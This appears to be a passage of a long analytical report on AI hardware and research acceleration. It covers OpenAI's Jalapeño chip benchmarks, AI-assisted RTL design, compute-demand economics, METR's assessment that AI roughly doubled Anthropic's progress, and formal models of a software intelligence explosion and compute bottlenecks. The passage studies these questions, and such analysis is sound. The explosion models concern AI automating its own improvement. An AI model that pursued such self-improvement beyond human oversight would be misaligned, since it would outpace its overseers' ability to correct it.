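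| Model | Tokens per kilowatt, relative to Nvidia | Fastest speed for one user (tokens a second) | Nvidia's fastest speed | Tokens per chip, relative to Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 1.9× | 1,459 | 535 | 1.1× |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.7× | 700 | 169 | 0.8× |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.5× | 694 | 182 | 0.8× |

The last two columns of ratios differ because the chips use different amounts of power. Manufacturers rate Jalapeño at 700 watts, the GB200 at 1,200 and the GB300 at 1,400. On the two larger models, one Jalapeño chip does less work at its peak than one GB300, but more work per watt. OpenAI argues that power is the better basis for comparison. That is reasonable for a company short of electricity, but one short of chips might prefer the GB300.

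OpenAI's largest figure by far comes from running DeepSeek R1 at 169 tokens a second per user, where Jalapeño produces 104 times as many tokens per kilowatt as the GB300. This is the fastest speed the GB300 reached in the test, and the GB300's total output at that speed is only about 1% of its peak. The figure shows that Jalapeño can give many users fast answers at once, but it is a poor guide to Jalapeño's advantage at ordinary speeds.

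Shan and colleagues watched the benchmark runs in OpenAI's laboratory and confirmed that the models answered mathematics questions about as accurately on Jalapeño as on Nvidia chips. However, OpenAI supplied the numbers, and the analysts did not see results for their preferred test, which uses long conversations with many turns. They also think Jalapeño should be compared with Nvidia's newer Rubin chip rather than Blackwell, because Rubin also uses HBM4, the latest type of high-bandwidth memory, and was already starting to reach customers. Based on Nvidia's figures, they put Rubin's performance per megawatt at 5.4 times that of the Blackwell-based GB200. The test conditions were different, so this does not show that Rubin is ahead of Jalapeño, but Jalapeño's lead of 1.5 to 1.9 times over Blackwell may not carry over to Rubin.

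### How AI takes part in chip design

Google made the best-known early attempt to design chips with AI. In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues used reinforcement learning to place a chip's large blocks. They reported that it took under six hours and matched or beat layouts by human experts. Google calls the method AlphaChip and has used it for several generations of its AI chips. Researchers led by Andrew Kahng at the University of California, San Diego, built their own version in 2023 and found that older methods and commercial software often did as well or better. Google's team replied that the researchers had skipped pre-training on earlier chips and had used far less computing power. Outsiders cannot rerun the original comparison because Google's designs are private. Google's continued use of AlphaChip suggests it is useful, but not that it is better than the best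 alternative.

Nvidia automated other parts of chip design. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* describes NVCell, a system that lays out the small standard circuits from which engineers build a chip. NVCell does overnight on one GPU what used to take eight engineers about ten months. Another system, PrefixRL, designed a circuit for adding 64-bit numbers that was 25% smaller than one from standard software.

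Those systems each do one narrow job, but more recently general language models have begun to rewrite RTL code. In November 2026, OpenAI described how its models had done this for Jalapeño, chips from AMD, and two small public processors. The Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网) gives a detailed account in *OpenAI 联手 AMD，在旗舰 GPU 中抠出 14% 物理极限*. OpenAI began in early 2025 with o3-mini, one of its first reasoning models. The models worked on the circuits that add, multiply and convert numbers. They tried different logic, shared hardware between operations, and divided calculations differently between clock cycles.

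Such changes can speed up a circuit that adds 16 numbers, for example. If the circuit adds them one after another, the signal passes through 15 adders in a row. If it adds them in pairs, then adds the pairs' totals, and so on, it still needs 15 adders (8 + 4 + 2 + 1), but the signal passes through only four. Designers can then run the clock faster or finish the sum in fewer cycles. Ordinary design software can simplify the logic between two registers, but the RTL code largely fixes where the registers are, and a model can move them by rewriting that code.

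In Jalapeño, one multiplier became about 15% smaller and produced its answer in one clock cycle instead of two. One adder also shrank by about 15%, with no change in speed. OpenAI estimates that the models' changes reduced the logic area of the chip's vector unit by about 13% and its matrix unit by about 10%. Engineers confirmed the improvements on finished chips. The 13% and 10% figures cover only the logic in those two types of unit, so the reduction for the whole chip is smaller.

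Moving registers also makes mistakes harder to find. If a multiplier finishes a cycle early but the next circuit still reads the answer a cycle later, it can read the wrong value. A register that looks unnecessary may be holding data while another part of the chip is paused, and removing it could lose a result. Tests that only check the arithmetic would miss both faults. In the work with AMD, the models therefore used verification software from Synopsys to check that each change preserved the original behaviour.

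According to webindia123's *AI models deliver up to 14% chip design gains in AMD collaboration* (2026), AI models improved parts of AMD's leading GPU by up to 14% in performance, power and area. These gains matter because engineers had already spent years improving the designs. OpenAI describes the gains as about a year of progress in less than five months. AMD has put some of the changes into a design it has sent for manufacturing. It also confirmed single-digit percentage gains on important parts of its next leading general-purpose processor.

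As 雷峰网 points out, nobody has published how the 14% divides between speed, power and area, so the figure does not mean that the finished GPU will be 14% faster. "Up to" also means that most gains were smaller. Measurements of the manufactured chips would give a better idea of the total gain.

OpenAI also ran a more controlled test on PicoRV32 and Ibex, two small processors whose designs are public. In one task, models improved the existing RTL code, and in the other they designed a processor from a written specification. A design scored zero if it failed the functional checks or took up more than 16 times the original area. All other designs received a score that combined instructions completed per clock cycle with estimated clock speed. Over 9,881 scored runs, GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average score on both processors for a similar amount of computation.

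The models generally did better when they started from the specification than when they modified existing code. This may be partly because the specification left out some features of the original processors, which made the task easier. The area limit was also generous, and the clock speeds were estimated before any physical layout. The test is good evidence that newer models are better at this work than older ones, but weaker evidence that they could design a commercial processor.

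It is also unclear how much AI contributed to Jalapeño's nine-month schedule. Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations* quotes OpenAI's president as saying that the models found improvements that would have taken human designers weeks to identify. Shan and colleagues accept that AI sped up the work, but also credit a large budget, pragmatic decisions and a very capable team. Nobody has compared the schedule with that of a similar team working without AI.

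### Redwood, a chip that nobody has manufactured

The startup Architect Labs announced in August 2026 that AI had designed a whole AI chip, called Redwood, in under two weeks. Two people wrote the specification, and the company's AI system then produced all the RTL code, tests, low-level software and kernels. Redwood is for robots, drones and other devices that must run models on little power.

Redwood is currently implemented on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. It runs language models with several billion weights at a clock speed of 250 megahertz. Architect Labs found no faults when it first loaded the design onto the FPGA. Its earlier tests had covered more than 95% of the code and of the listed functions, which is good coverage but does not rule out rarer faults.

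The performance figures are projections. Architect Labs estimated how Redwood would perform if Samsung made it with an 8-nanometre process, and compared that estimate with measurements of Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, which uses a similar process. Redwood is projected to do 1.75 times as much work with 1.9 times less power, or about 3.4 times as much work per watt. A real chip's speed and power also depend on its physical layout, which an FPGA cannot test. In *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, the analyst Peddie (2026) describes the project as still "a prototype and a projection".

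Redwood is much smaller than a data-centre chip, so two weeks is not a guide to how quickly AI could design the next Jalapeño. The time needed for changes may matter more. Architect Labs says its system can regenerate, check and redeploy the hardware in under 48 hours after a change to the specification, except for tests of the full chip, which take as long as the verification software needs. At that speed, designers could try many specifications against the latest models before choosing one.

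### What AI can and cannot speed up

AI has so far shortened the stages that consist of writing and checking code. It helps with RTL, parts of physical design, kernels and some of the work on the first chips. Verification benefits less than writing, because simulating a whole chip takes a long time no matter how quickly a model proposes changes.

Jalapeño's dates show how much time this could save. The chip took about nine months from initial design to tape-out and will have taken about 14 more to reach data centres, 23 in total. If AI halved the design time, the total would fall to 18.5 months, a reduction of 20%. If design took no time, the total would still be 14 months. Further savings would have to come from fabrication, packaging and qualification. A factory needs months to build up the layers of a chip, and engineers need time to test its reliability.

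AI also does little to increase the supply of manufactured parts. TSMC makes most of the world's leading AI chips, and a new factory takes years to build. Each Jalapeño chip needs six modules of high-bandwidth memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory in large quantities. A company with a new design still has to compete for the same factory time and memory. But better designs can get more work out of each chip, so AI can increase the available computing power even when the number of chips is fixed.

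### Does efficient software reduce the demand for chips?

If a new method halves the computing needed for each answer, users could get the same answers from half as many chips. But answers would also be cheaper, so people would ask for more of them. Economists call this the rebound effect. Its size depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε (epsilon), which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. If the quantity bought is proportional to price^(−ε), then:

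**spending = price × quantity ∝ price^(1 − ε)**

Suppose software improvements cut the price of AI work to a tenth.

| | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of AI work bought | 3.2 times as much | 32 times as much |
| Total spending | Falls to 32% | Rises 3.2-fold |
| Chip operations needed | Fall to 32% | Rise 3.2-fold |

Spending and chip operations change by the same factor here because each piece of work needs a tenth of the operations. More efficient software increases the demand for chips if the elasticity is above 1 and reduces it if the elasticity is below 1.

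In early 2025, DeepSeek released a strong model that had cost relatively little to train, and many commentators expected sales of AI chips to fall. Others, including Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, cited the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently sometimes increases its total consumption. An essay for Epoch AI soon afterwards agreed with Nadella's conclusion but not with the argument. Efficiency has often increased the total use of water, but more efficient cars have mostly reduced the cost of driving, and AI could follow either pattern.

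The essay looks at the history of computing instead. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that the inflation-adjusted cost of a computation fell by a factor of more than a trillion between 1945 and 2006. As prices fell, spending on computers grew from a negligible share of US GDP in 1959 to about 1% by 2000. The share fell after the dot-com crash, even though computing kept getting cheaper, and was about 0.6% by early 2025. For AI, the essay finds that spending on computing rose more than a thousandfold during a period when software efficiency roughly tripled each year.

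This is good evidence that efficient software has not reduced spending so far, but it does not give a value for ε. Spending might have risen for other reasons, such as ChatGPT's success or investors' hopes, and might have risen faster or more slowly if software had not improved. A direct estimate would need a price change with little else changing. 0dev's *OpenAI Uses AI to Tape Out Custom Jalapeño Chip in 9 Months*, an anonymous post, reports one possible example, in which OpenAI cut the price of its small model Luna by 80% and adoption rose tenfold. If adoption means the amount of use, this implies an elasticity of about 1.4 (log 10 ÷ log 5) and a doubling of revenue. But some of the new users probably switched from other companies' models, so the elasticity for AI as a whole would be lower.

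The Epoch AI essay gives two reasons to expect a high elasticity. First, better methods can make large training runs more worthwhile, because the same compute produces a more capable model. This applies to methods that still help at the largest scale, and less to distillation, which mostly makes existing capabilities cheaper. Second, cheap AI can replace other things people pay for, above all labour. Wages are about 60% of US GDP, roughly 100 times the share spent on computing hardware in early 2025.

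Demand may also saturate, as it did for mobile phones. People bought them in huge numbers at first, but few want a second one. If AI stopped improving at roughly the level of a good chatbot, most people would eventually have all the answers they wanted, and a method that halved the compute per answer would mainly reduce the number of chips needed. The essay's author accepts this reasoning but expects AI to keep moving into new kinds of work.

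Saturation has since come to look more distant because agents can spend hours on a single task. A person can read only so many answers in a day, but no similar limit applies to the work agents can do in the background. Demand could still saturate in one use while growing in another, so ε probably differs between markets and will change over time.

### From better models to more chips

Companies that develop AI say that better models attract more customers, whose payments buy more computing power, which helps to train and run still better models. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, makes this argument in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* and adds that chips designed for OpenAI's own workloads speed up this loop.

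OpenAI's accounts of its growth fit this description. In January 2026, Friar published figures for its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) and computing capacity. The last column divides revenue by capacity.

| Year | Annualised revenue | Computing capacity | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $2 billion | 0.2 gigawatts | $10 billion |
| 2024 | $6 billion | 0.6 gigawatts | $10 billion |
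| 2025 | More than $20 billion | 1.9 gigawatts | About $10.5 billion |

OpenAI's revenue and computing capacity both roughly tripled each year. Friar concludes that more computing power would have brought in more revenue, but the figures are equally consistent with OpenAI buying capacity because it expected customers. Revenue per gigawatt hardly changed, although chips and software both became much more efficient. The efficiency gains apparently went into lower prices, more capable models and research.

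Investors provide much of the money before any revenue arrives. In early 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta told shareholders they planned to spend a combined total of roughly $500 billion that year on data centres and other long-lived assets. The feedback loop between AI software and hardware therefore depends on expected as well as current capability. A change in expectations could affect chip orders within months, long before it affected the number of chips in use.

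If spending on computing hardware started at 0.6% of GDP and kept tripling each year, it would equal all US wages in just over four years. Growth in spending will therefore slow well before then unless AI takes over a large share of the work that people now do for pay.

### What could break the loop

Governments can prevent some buyers from using the chips they want. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips located in other countries. According to *The Business Times*, Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely. In early December Congress was considering stricter controls. Such rules may not reduce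 total chip sales while other customers are waiting to buy, but they change who can use the chips. They also encourage Chinese companies to buy domestic chips and to write software that needs less computing power, as DeepSeek did with its slower H800s.

Local opposition affects where companies can build data centres. On 3 November 2026, US voters sided against them in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to a CNBC count reported by *Political Wire*. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents worried about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, according to *Capital B*. A developer that loses a vote can look for another site, so these results probably delay construction and raise its cost rather than put a fixed limit on it. The effect would be larger if states adopted similar restrictions.

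New sites also need electricity, and power grids grow much more slowly than orders for chips. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency projected that data centres' annual electricity use would more than double, from about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 to about 945 in 2030. New transmission lines take four to eight years to build in advanced economies, and the agency estimated that slow grid connections could delay about a fifth of planned data-centre projects. Where power is the limit, a chip that does 1.5 times as much work per watt is worth almost as much as a site that is 50% larger, which helps explain why OpenAI reports Jalapeño's results per kilowatt.

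Finance may be the least predictable limit. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion. At $10 billion of revenue per gigawatt each year, revenue would take five or six years to match the cost of construction, before paying for electricity or staff. By then many of the chips would be out of date. The comparison is rough, since OpenAI rents much of its capacity and uses part of it for research that may pay off later. But it shows that investors are relying on revenue per gigawatt to rise. More efficient chips and software will raise it only if competition does not push prices down just as fast.

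## Is AI now speeding up its own development?

Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips, but this loop is slow because companies have to build factories and data centres. The loop through research is shorter. If better models speed up the work of the people who train the next ones, the next improvement arrives sooner, and the rate of progress then depends on how capable the models already are.

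This feedback makes trends harder to extend, because extending a trend means assuming that AI's current level does not affect how fast it improves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software efficiency first takes 12 months to double, and that each doubling makes research 20% faster. The second doubling then takes 10 months and the third 8.3. After two doublings, this path is only two months ahead of a constant rate, a gap that would be hard to detect in benchmark data. After six, it is two years ahead, having taken 48 months instead of 72.

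A straight trend does not rule out feedback. Research gets harder as people use up the easier ideas, so for a while AI's help may only keep progress at its old rate. Older data provide little evidence about how strong the feedback is, since earlier models were too weak to contribute much.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The fullest public evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, released on 5 November 2026. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They also held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that the team saw scores for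 unreleased models but did not ask to try the models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the capability index, and the result depends on how the data are analyzed.

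| Analysis of the index | Speed since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes mainly from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a one-time jump at Claude Mythos Preview, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also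 fits well.

Training compute was already growing before October 2025, so it could explain the acceleration only if it had started to grow faster. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal figures and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace has doubled, this means it would have been about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. Anthropic's own staff did not agree on a figure.

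Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR states that the redactions cover a majority of the evidence the team found most informative. The missing material includes important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that this information could help other developers go faster.

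An earlier case shows how much such editing can matter. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said this was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the document's leading indicators.

### Other explanations for the acceleration

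In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist offered a simpler explanation for METR's findings. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed a similar acceleration, but not until late 2025. Perhaps both companies got the same one-off benefit from reinforcement learning, and Anthropic got it later. This would also help explain why the acceleration looks smaller when METR includes every developer.

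METR partly agrees, since it does not attribute most of the early acceleration to AI. The two explanations differ more about the future. A one-off change in training methods should leave Anthropic with a faster but steady rate of progress, while AI speeding up its own development should keep raising that rate unless something offsets it. One year of noisy scores is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

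Results from OpenAI suggest that reinforcement learning does not fully explain the recent acceleration in AI progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) discusses data that OpenAI published on 13 models it has trained since GPT-3.5. The data include each base model's log-perplexity, a measure of its error in predicting text before post-training. This fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Reinforcement learning during post-training cannot directly explain a gain made before it. Possible explanations include larger training runs, better data and help from AI. The test text comes from OpenAI's own code, so the models may have improved less at predicting other kinds of text.

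A different objection concerns the computing power that researchers use for experiments, which is separate from the compute that goes into the final training run. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), Karthik Tadepalli argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more computing power. Tadepalli uses this model:

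**software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45**

If labour and experiment compute both rise by the same factor, labour contributes 55% of the gain, measured in doublings. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half. The objection depends on how much experiment compute Anthropic added and on what counts as AI's contribution. If the company bought the compute because AI had given researchers more ideas to test, AI also indirectly caused the gain from compute.

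### How much faster do researchers work?

Doubling the speed of overall progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result. Progress comes from both training compute and software. If software's share of past growth was *s*, and training compute keeps growing as before, software has to improve faster by this factor:

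**required speed-up in software = 1 + 1/s**

If the share is between a half and two-thirds, the factor is 3 to 2.5, which is Cotra's starting range. The wider range found earlier, from 30% to 71%, gives a factor of 4.3 to 2.4.

Researchers' labour is in turn only one input to software progress. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, and only labour increases, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up. Cotra allows for a software speed-up of 2 to 3 times, which requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. She raises this to roughly 10 times because ideas have been getting harder to find during the faster period. This is like giving each researcher ten days of work per calendar day, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers.

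In Tadepalli's model, tripling software progress takes 7.4 times as much labour if experiment compute stays on its old path, but only three times as much if compute rises by the same factor as labour.

Other evidence on researchers' productivity varies just as widely. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their work. METR treats this as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noted that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic also reported that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–24. Kwa (2026), of METR, argues that coding agents alone must therefore have more than doubled researchers' effective output. This argument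 assumes that a line of code is as valuable as it used to be, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), released on 18 November, estimates how often coding agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the results.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
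|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, so the rise does not measure capability alone. The table understates the improvement if researchers handed over harder work as agents improved, but overstates it if they learned which tasks agents do well and started handing over more of those.

Success also varied by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs models for users. This unevenness limits the overall gain. If AI did three-quarters of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only four times as fast. For a tenfold uplift, the work left to people could take at most a tenth of the original total time. OpenAI's figures do not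 rule out a tenfold uplift at the company, since agents can save time on tasks they do not finish alone, but they make that number look high.

OpenAI's researchers also answered a hypothetical question about what they would trade for their agents. The median answer was 40% of the team's headcount or 30% of its compute. Taken literally, the headcount answer means that 60 people with agents do as much as 100 without them, an uplift of about 1.7. People may answer cautiously when the question involves losing colleagues, but 1.7 is still far from 12, and neither figure comes from an experiment.

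The question has practical consequences for Anthropic, whose safety policy sets a threshold at which AI has doubled the overall pace of progress from the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. In a filing ahead of its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that the company already has.

### When would software progress run away?

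A software intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without needing more chips. Whether this is possible depends on the returns to research, *r*. If *E* is all the research effort to date and *S* is software efficiency:

**S ∝ Eʳ**

Doubling *S* therefore requires multiplying *E* by 2^(1/r). If *r* is 0.5, for example, cumulative effort must quadruple each time efficiency doubles. Each doubling also takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before.

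Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, provided that running models gets cheaper along with training them. The work has grown by a factor of 2^(1/r) and the workforce by a factor of 2, so:

**time for a doubling ÷ time for the previous one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)**

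Each doubling takes less time than the last if *r* is above 1, and more time if *r* is below 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling's length relative to the last | 1.35 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Second doubling | 8.1 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| Third doubling | 10.9 months | 6 months | 3.0 months |
| Fifth doubling | 19.7 months | 6 months | 1.5 months |
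| First five doublings together | 59 months | 30 months | 17 months |

With *r* at 2, the formula fits infinitely many doublings into less than 21 months, which no real process can do. Software must eventually approach the best that a given chip can do, and *r* would fall before then. Training could also become a limit, since the fifth doubling in the last column takes only six weeks and developers take weeks or months to pre-train a new model. Developers could improve a model through post-training or use efficiency gains to shorten their training runs, but shorter runs would leave less of those gains for making the model better.

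### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing past growth in software efficiency with past growth in research effort. When both grow exponentially, *r* is the logarithm of the yearly growth factor for efficiency divided by the logarithm of the factor for effort. The table gives *r* for three of the earlier growth rates for software efficiency, with effort measured by either the headcount of AI laboratories, which grows by a factor of about 2.4 a year, or their spending on compute, which grows by a factor of about 3.7.

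| Growth in software efficiency per year | r, if effort means headcount | r, if effort means compute spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 3× | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 10× | 2.6 | 1.8 |

These rough calculations fall on both sides of 1, as do the published estimates. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that *r* was about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision, with wide uncertainty. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought used a central value of 1.2 for AI software at the start of an explosion, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Each doubling would take 11% less time than the last if *r* were 1.2, and 2.8 times as long as the last if it were 0.4.

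Estimates of how much AI speeds up its own development could be too low or too high. A better model does better research as well as costing less to run, so counting only the number of AI systems doing research understates the feedback. But some improvements depend on scale, which makes past returns to research look higher than they would be with fixed hardware, because growing compute produced some of the measured gain. Past data also come from a period when people did almost all the research.

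### Compute bottlenecks

The calculation so far treats research as something that more AI researchers can always speed up. But researchers need chips to test their ideas. A compute bottleneck arises when more research labour cannot replace scarce computing power. Economists describe this with a constant-elasticity production function. For labour *L* and experiment compute *C*, with equal weights:

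**research output = (½Lᵖ + ½Cᵖ)^(1/p), where p = 1 − 1/σ**

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. Suppose σ is 0.5, so that *p* is −1, and compute stays at 1. The formula becomes:

**research output = 2L ÷ (L + 1)**

With *L* at 1, output is 1. Ten times as much labour raises it to 1.82, and a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98. No amount raises it above 2, so even unlimited labour would at most double the speed of research. This ceiling depends heavily on σ.

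| Labour | Output, σ = 0.5 | Output, σ = 0.8 | Output, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 5.3 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 16 | No ceiling |

The ceiling applies to the speed of research, so software would keep improving after research reached it. But a larger AI workforce could no longer speed up research, and each doubling would take longer than the last, whatever the value of *r*.

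Even without a ceiling, scarce compute makes an explosion harder. In Tadepalli's model, σ is 1 and labour has an exponent of 0.55. Doubling the AI workforce then raises research output by a factor of only 2^0.55, or 1.46, and *r* has to exceed 1.8 instead of 1 for progress to accelerate. This higher threshold is well above Davidson and Houlden's central value for *r*.

The usual reply is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If an experiment needs half as many operations, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. If every software gain did this, labour and experiment compute would in effect double together and the threshold would return to 1. Better researchers may also choose more informative experiments, or stop failing ones sooner. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether researchers can keep learning what they need from experiments that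 use less compute.

In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ, which describes how easily research labour can replace experiment compute, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. They found that labour could easily replace compute when they counted compute in the ordinary way, but could hardly replace it when they measured compute relative to the size of frontier models. The second measure is more appropriate if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the models they are meant to improve.

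METR's findings are evidence against the strictest bottlenecks. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that more labour has already produced a twofold speed-up without compute limiting it, but still considers a later bottleneck plausible. Cotra estimates that software progress at Anthropic must have sped up 2.5 to 3 times, which is above the ceiling of 2 in the example. The argument is weaker if Anthropic also increased its experiment compute faster than before, as Tadepalli suspects.

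*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR's detailed evidence on this is redacted. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more. This shows that labour was the scarce input before. It also suggests that compute could become scarce next, since each extra experiment needs chips.

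### Does scale-dependent software strengthen the bottleneck?

If important improvements help mainly at large scale, a fixed stock of chips limits progress in two ways. Researchers have to test these improvements in large experiments, and they can run only a few of these. The improvements also help less if the final training run cannot grow, as Forethought's calculation for a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP showed.

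The reply that better software lets researchers run experiments with less compute is weaker here. In the MIT experiments, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the number of operations actually performed. Doubling software efficiency does not double that number, so it would not by itself produce the gains that depend on performing more operations.

Researchers may also be able to identify promising methods from small experiments by measuring how fast results improve with compute, as the MIT team did. A huge AI workforce could run many such comparisons, although extrapolating from them to large scales is very uncertain. Another option is to train for longer on the same chips. Extending a three-month run to a year would provide four times the compute but make the development cycle much slower.

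Recent evidence also suggests that progress doesn't depend strongly on scale. Ho found that capabilities improved with little growth in training compute, and METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration. But neither finding comes from a company whose compute had stopped growing. Developers may still be making improvements that earlier growth in compute made possible, and only a period of nearly constant compute would show how long they could continue.

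### Faster and slower feedback

AI can speed up its own development through software, chip design or chip production. The earlier account of chip development suggests that the delay is very different for each route.

| What AI improves | Approximate delay before AI research benefits | Main cause of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Days to months | Experiments and training runs |
| Chip design | About two years | Manufacturing, testing and installation |
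| Chip production | Several years | Building factories, power supplies and data centres |

A better kernel can make every suitable chip already in use more productive within days, while a better chip design affects only chips made afterwards. Making more chips requires new factories and equipment, unless AI finds ways to increase the output of existing ones.

If *r* is well above 1 and compute bottlenecks are weak, most of a software explosion could therefore take place before AI-designed chips arrived in large numbers. The slower loops matter more if *r* is below 1. With fixed hardware, progress would then slow down, but growing hardware could sustain it. Suppose again that AI does all the research, that better software makes experiments cheaper too, and that the computing power available for research doubles every year. Research effort grows with both hardware and software, and software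 in turn grows *r* times as fast as effort, counted in doublings. Solving for the steady rate gives:

**software doublings per hardware doubling = r ÷ (1 − r)**

With *r* at 0.7, growth in software efficiency would settle at 2.3 doublings a year, or about fivefold. If hardware growth slowed to one doubling every two years, software growth would eventually halve as well. Limits on chip production, electricity or investment would then slow software almost as directly as hardware, even if the research were fully automated.

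## How well have forecasts of AI progress done?

Models of AI speeding up its own development depend on values of *r* and σ that nobody can measure well, so people mostly forecast milestone dates by judgement or by extending a trend. Several groups have collected such forecasts since 2022, and many of the forecast dates have now passed. Most forecasters underestimated AI's capabilities and revenue. They predicted its early economic effects more accurately, and some expected the public to worry about AI sooner than it did.

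### The 2022 tournament

Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of predicting events, mostly in geopolitics. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions whose answers became known. The table gives the average probability that each group assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

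| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures. But all four resulted from better language models, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

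The same forecasters expected clean hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to advance much faster than they did, so general pessimism about technology does not explain the errors. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend.

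### FrontierMath, time horizons and revenue

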